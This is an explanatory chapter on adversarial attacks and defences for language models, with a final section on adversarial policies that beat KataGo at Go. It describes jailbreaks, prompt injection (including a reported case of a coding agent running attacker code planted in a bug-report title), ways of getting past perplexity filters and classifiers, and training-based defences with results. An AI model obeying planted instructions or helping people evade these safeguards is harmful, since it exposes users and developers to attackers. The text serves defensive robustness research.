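Anyone with access to a chatbot can type whatever they like, so attackers of language models normally have unconstrained inputs. Text also has no natural measure of how large a change is. Defenders therefore combine several methods, one of which uses the norm ball from image research as a substitute for unbounded attacks.

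### What replaces a norm

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount, as they can change a pixel value by 8/255. Researchers can count changed words, much as the l0 norm counts changed pixel values, but this count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "The patient may take aspirin" reverses the advice, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

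The attacker's goals differ too. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse to give, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an attacker has planted instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent read the title of a bug report and ran the attacker's code.

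A chatbot does not choose from a list of classes, but it is usually clear that it should refuse a harmful request or ignore a planted instruction. The table matches attacks on text to their nearest counterparts for images.

| Text | Image counterpart | Correct response | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few edited words | l0 change | Usually the same as before, though one word can alter it | Training on edited text |
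| A bounded shift in the model's internal representation of a text | l2 change | The original's, by assumption, since most shifts match no real text | None needed against users, who cannot make such shifts; defenders use them for training |
| An unreadable string | Fooling image | None for the string alone; refusal if it accompanies a harmful request | A filter for improbable text |
| A fluent request that looks ordinary | Unrestricted adversarial example | Refusal, if a person can see that the request is harmful | Classifiers on inputs and outputs, and training on fluent attacks |

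### Counting edits

Counting edits works best when failure is easy to define. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. An attack on a reranker succeeds if an edited, irrelevant passage ranks first.

Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits. Simple typing errors and word swaps succeeded against an ordinary reranker in 94.2% of cases, after 122 edits on average (counting each failed attack as 512). Training on such edits lowered the success rate to 75.6% and raised the average number of edits to 270. The success rate depends heavily on the limit, and they warn that a small limit can make a weak model look robust.

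Certificates are also possible for language models. In 2021 Jiehang Zeng and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to text by hiding random words instead of adding noise. Such a certificate covers only a limited number of changed words, so it gives little protection against a user who can write a new message.

### Filters for improbable text

Some automated attacks search for a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely. The result is usually gibberish, and a defender can exploit that by measuring its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict:

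$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. A long string of tokens drawn at random from a list of 50,000 typically has a perplexity of at least 50,000. Chen and colleagues think classifiers based on perplexity can easily stop unreadable attacks.

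Averaging perplexity over a long message can hide a short string with high perplexity. If 480 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 20 tokens have a perplexity of 50,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 27. A filter can score short stretches separately, but then it will also flag more harmless text, such as serial numbers and passages in rare languages.

SmoothLLM, a defence in Robey's thesis, exploits the tendency of unreadable attack strings to stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of a message, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses.

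Neither perplexity filtering nor adding typing errors is well suited to stopping fluent attacks. A perplexity filter detects out-of-distribution inputs, but a harmful request can be ordinary text with low perplexity. Such a request also remains clear after a few typing errors. Robey describes an automated attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language. On average, it took 34 seconds and cost about three cents to find a successful prompt.

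### A bounded stand-in for unbounded attacks

Searching through possible texts for every training attack is slow, and continuous adversarial training avoids that search. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the defender can use PGD on these numbers as if they were pixels. Given a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i} \; \log p_\theta\big(y \mid E(x) + \delta\big),$$

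where *E*(*x*) is the sequence of embeddings and $\delta_i$ is the shift of the *i*-th one. Training then makes *y* less likely at the shifted point and a safe answer more likely. It also includes ordinary requests, so that the model stays useful.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares the two methods on a version of Llama 2, applying l2 perturbations to either the embeddings or the activations at the fourth layer. Deeper layers handle more abstract features, so a small perturbation there may correspond to a larger change in the text.

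Users cannot submit most of the points in these balls, and any number of the texts they can submit lie outside them, so whether the training helps against real attacks has to be tested by experiment. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with a radius of 0.05, taking less than 17 minutes per model. The table gives the success rates, before and after training, of one attack that adds a string and one that rewrites the request. Usefulness is the share of ordinary requests for which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older model.

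| Model | Added string | Rewritten request | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

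The bounded stand-in protects against attacks outside its bounds, including fluent ones, but it lowered average usefulness from 83% to 47%. Some of the apparent protection may come from this loss, since a model that answers everything badly also gives fewer usable answers to harmful requests. Fu and Wang propose a variant that kept Vicuna's usefulness at 65.1%, but the rewriting attack succeeded against it 16.0% of the time, up from 7.8%.

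*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off for some models. On Zephyr-7B, continuous training cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 85.6% to 5.0%, with little loss on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their own method gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. One version cut the rate on Llama-3-8B to 0%, but the model's score on simple harmless requests fell to 65%. The attack figures come from only 40 harmful requests, so one extra success raises the rate for a single kind of attack by 2.5 percentage points.

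*MixAT* (2025) combines continuous attacks with paraphrased attacks in real text. Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 1.25% against MixAT on Zephyr-7B.

Why a small ball should help at all is less clear. Fu and Wang prove a result for a simplified language model that solves regression problems from *N* examples in its prompt. If an attacker alters *M* of the examples by at most ρ each, the error under attack is at most of order

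$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches its inputs). For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius ε gives a smaller bound. But the attacker in the theorem still has a limit, ρ, and the bound grows with it. The theorem explains how robustness can pass from embeddings to inputs, not why it should extend to arbitrary text.

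The transfer is also uneven. Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker on bounded shifts of its embeddings, which raised the average number of simple edits needed to beat it from 122 to 168. The training barely helped against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the passage's score 21.1% of the time before training and 20.1% after. Training on inserted sentences cut that to 0.2%, but left the model slightly easier to beat with edits. A combination of methods did better than the ordinary model against both attacks. The embedding attack used in training took only one gradient step, so a stronger one might have transferred better.

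### Training on attacks in real text

Chen and colleagues trained a model directly on prompt injections. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate below 10% against the best earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. They attribute this to weak training attacks and to a training objective that kept the model close to the undefended one even on inputs with an injection, where the undefended model behaves badly.

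Their replacement specifies a different target for those inputs:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here π is the distribution of a model's responses. The model should respond to a document with a planted instruction exactly as the undefended model responds to the same document without it. The defender planted the instruction and still has the clean document, so the undefended model's response to it can serve as the target, just as the original input's label does for a perturbed input in norm-ball training. No norm is needed because the software marks the document as untrusted, and no instruction inside an untrusted document should change the response, however long the instruction is.

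A version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters was trained on strong prompt injections, found by an automated search that tried up to 240 candidates for each training example. When attackers had 800 attempts at each of a set of realistic tasks, they succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. This matched the security of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which has several defences of its own. The trained model showed no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks.

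These results are much better than those of the bounded stand-in, but they are for an easier problem than jailbreaking. Marking untrusted text does not help against a jailbreak, because the attack comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The 8.8% is also a lower bound on the true risk, and it may not hold up, since Meta-SecAlign's early figures looked good too.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

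A developer can also place classifiers before and after the model. An input classifier has to recognise a harmful request in any wording or language. An output classifier's task may be easier because, however the attacker writes the input, the output must contain something the attacker can use, just as spam must contain its payload.

An attacker who knows both classifiers can attack them and the model together, as Carlini and Wagner did with detectors for images. Hiding the classifiers' scores makes this harder. Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time can also miss a harmful project that someone has divided into innocent-looking questions. No classifier of this kind, whether it judges one exchange or many, protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run the model without it.

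### Images bring the norm back

Many language models now accept images, so attackers can use gradients to perturb the pixels. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models that do part of their reasoning in internal signals instead of words. Models that accept images had limited robustness to pixel-level perturbations, and the altered images could also fool other models, though how often depended on the dataset. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP confidently matches captions with a vast range of noise, which is another reason to expect models that accept images to be vulnerable to attack.

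A user attacking a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small, but an attacker may have one when people will see an image before an AI agent reads it, as with the scanned invoice. A filter for improbable text would not examine the image's pixels. But the model that Chen and colleagues defended resisted prompt injections in images, although they had not trained it to, so some protection can carry over from text to images.

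### Language models in 2026

Human experts and automated attacks can both still consistently get past the safeguards of state-of-the-art language models. One large competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. But developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes.

That matters most against attackers with little time or few attempts. It matters less if one person can find an attack and pass it on to thousands of others, because the effort needed to find the attack is then a poor guide to the effort needed to reuse it.

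### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go should be easier to defend, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, the rules determine who has won, and the best programs play far better than people. Making a program robust also need not weaken its ordinary play, since the aim is to beat every opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found opponents that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

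Each opponent, or adversarial policy, was trained only to beat one fixed version of the Go program KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. The first opponent led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. A simple rule against early passes stopped this attack.

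Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo does not detect the threat in time. Although the opponent loses to amateurs, this "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. It also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

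Even the best humans struggle to beat KataGo by ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

The cyclic attack succeeds using only legal moves, without any small perturbation. It leads the game into positions that KataGo probably met too rarely in self-play to learn how to judge. A person can see which stones are in danger in these positions, so a correct answer exists.

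### Three defences tested

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in late 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the version from May 2023 won 94.1% of games against the original attacker even without search. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the convolutional design was causing the vulnerability. The table shows how often the attacker won.

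| Defence | Earlier attack | Attack retrained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the retrained attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But after the developer added the new attacks to KataGo's training, another retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at the same number of visits. A separate attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

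Most of the new attacks were again cyclic, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. People can handle these variations without much trouble, but the networks seem to learn particular cases and not the general idea. One attack was of an entirely new kind, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The vision transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents with the same blind spots. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, says in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that people can still beat top programs with deliberately senseless play, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The article gives no game records, so his claim is weaker evidence than the experiments.

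Because defending against any fixed attack took little computation, Tseng and colleagues think training on enough different attacks might work. However, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest finding attacks faster with latent adversarial training, which would use bounded changes to the network's internal activations as a stand-in for real attacks in Go as well. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents and continuing to update the program while attackers are probing it.
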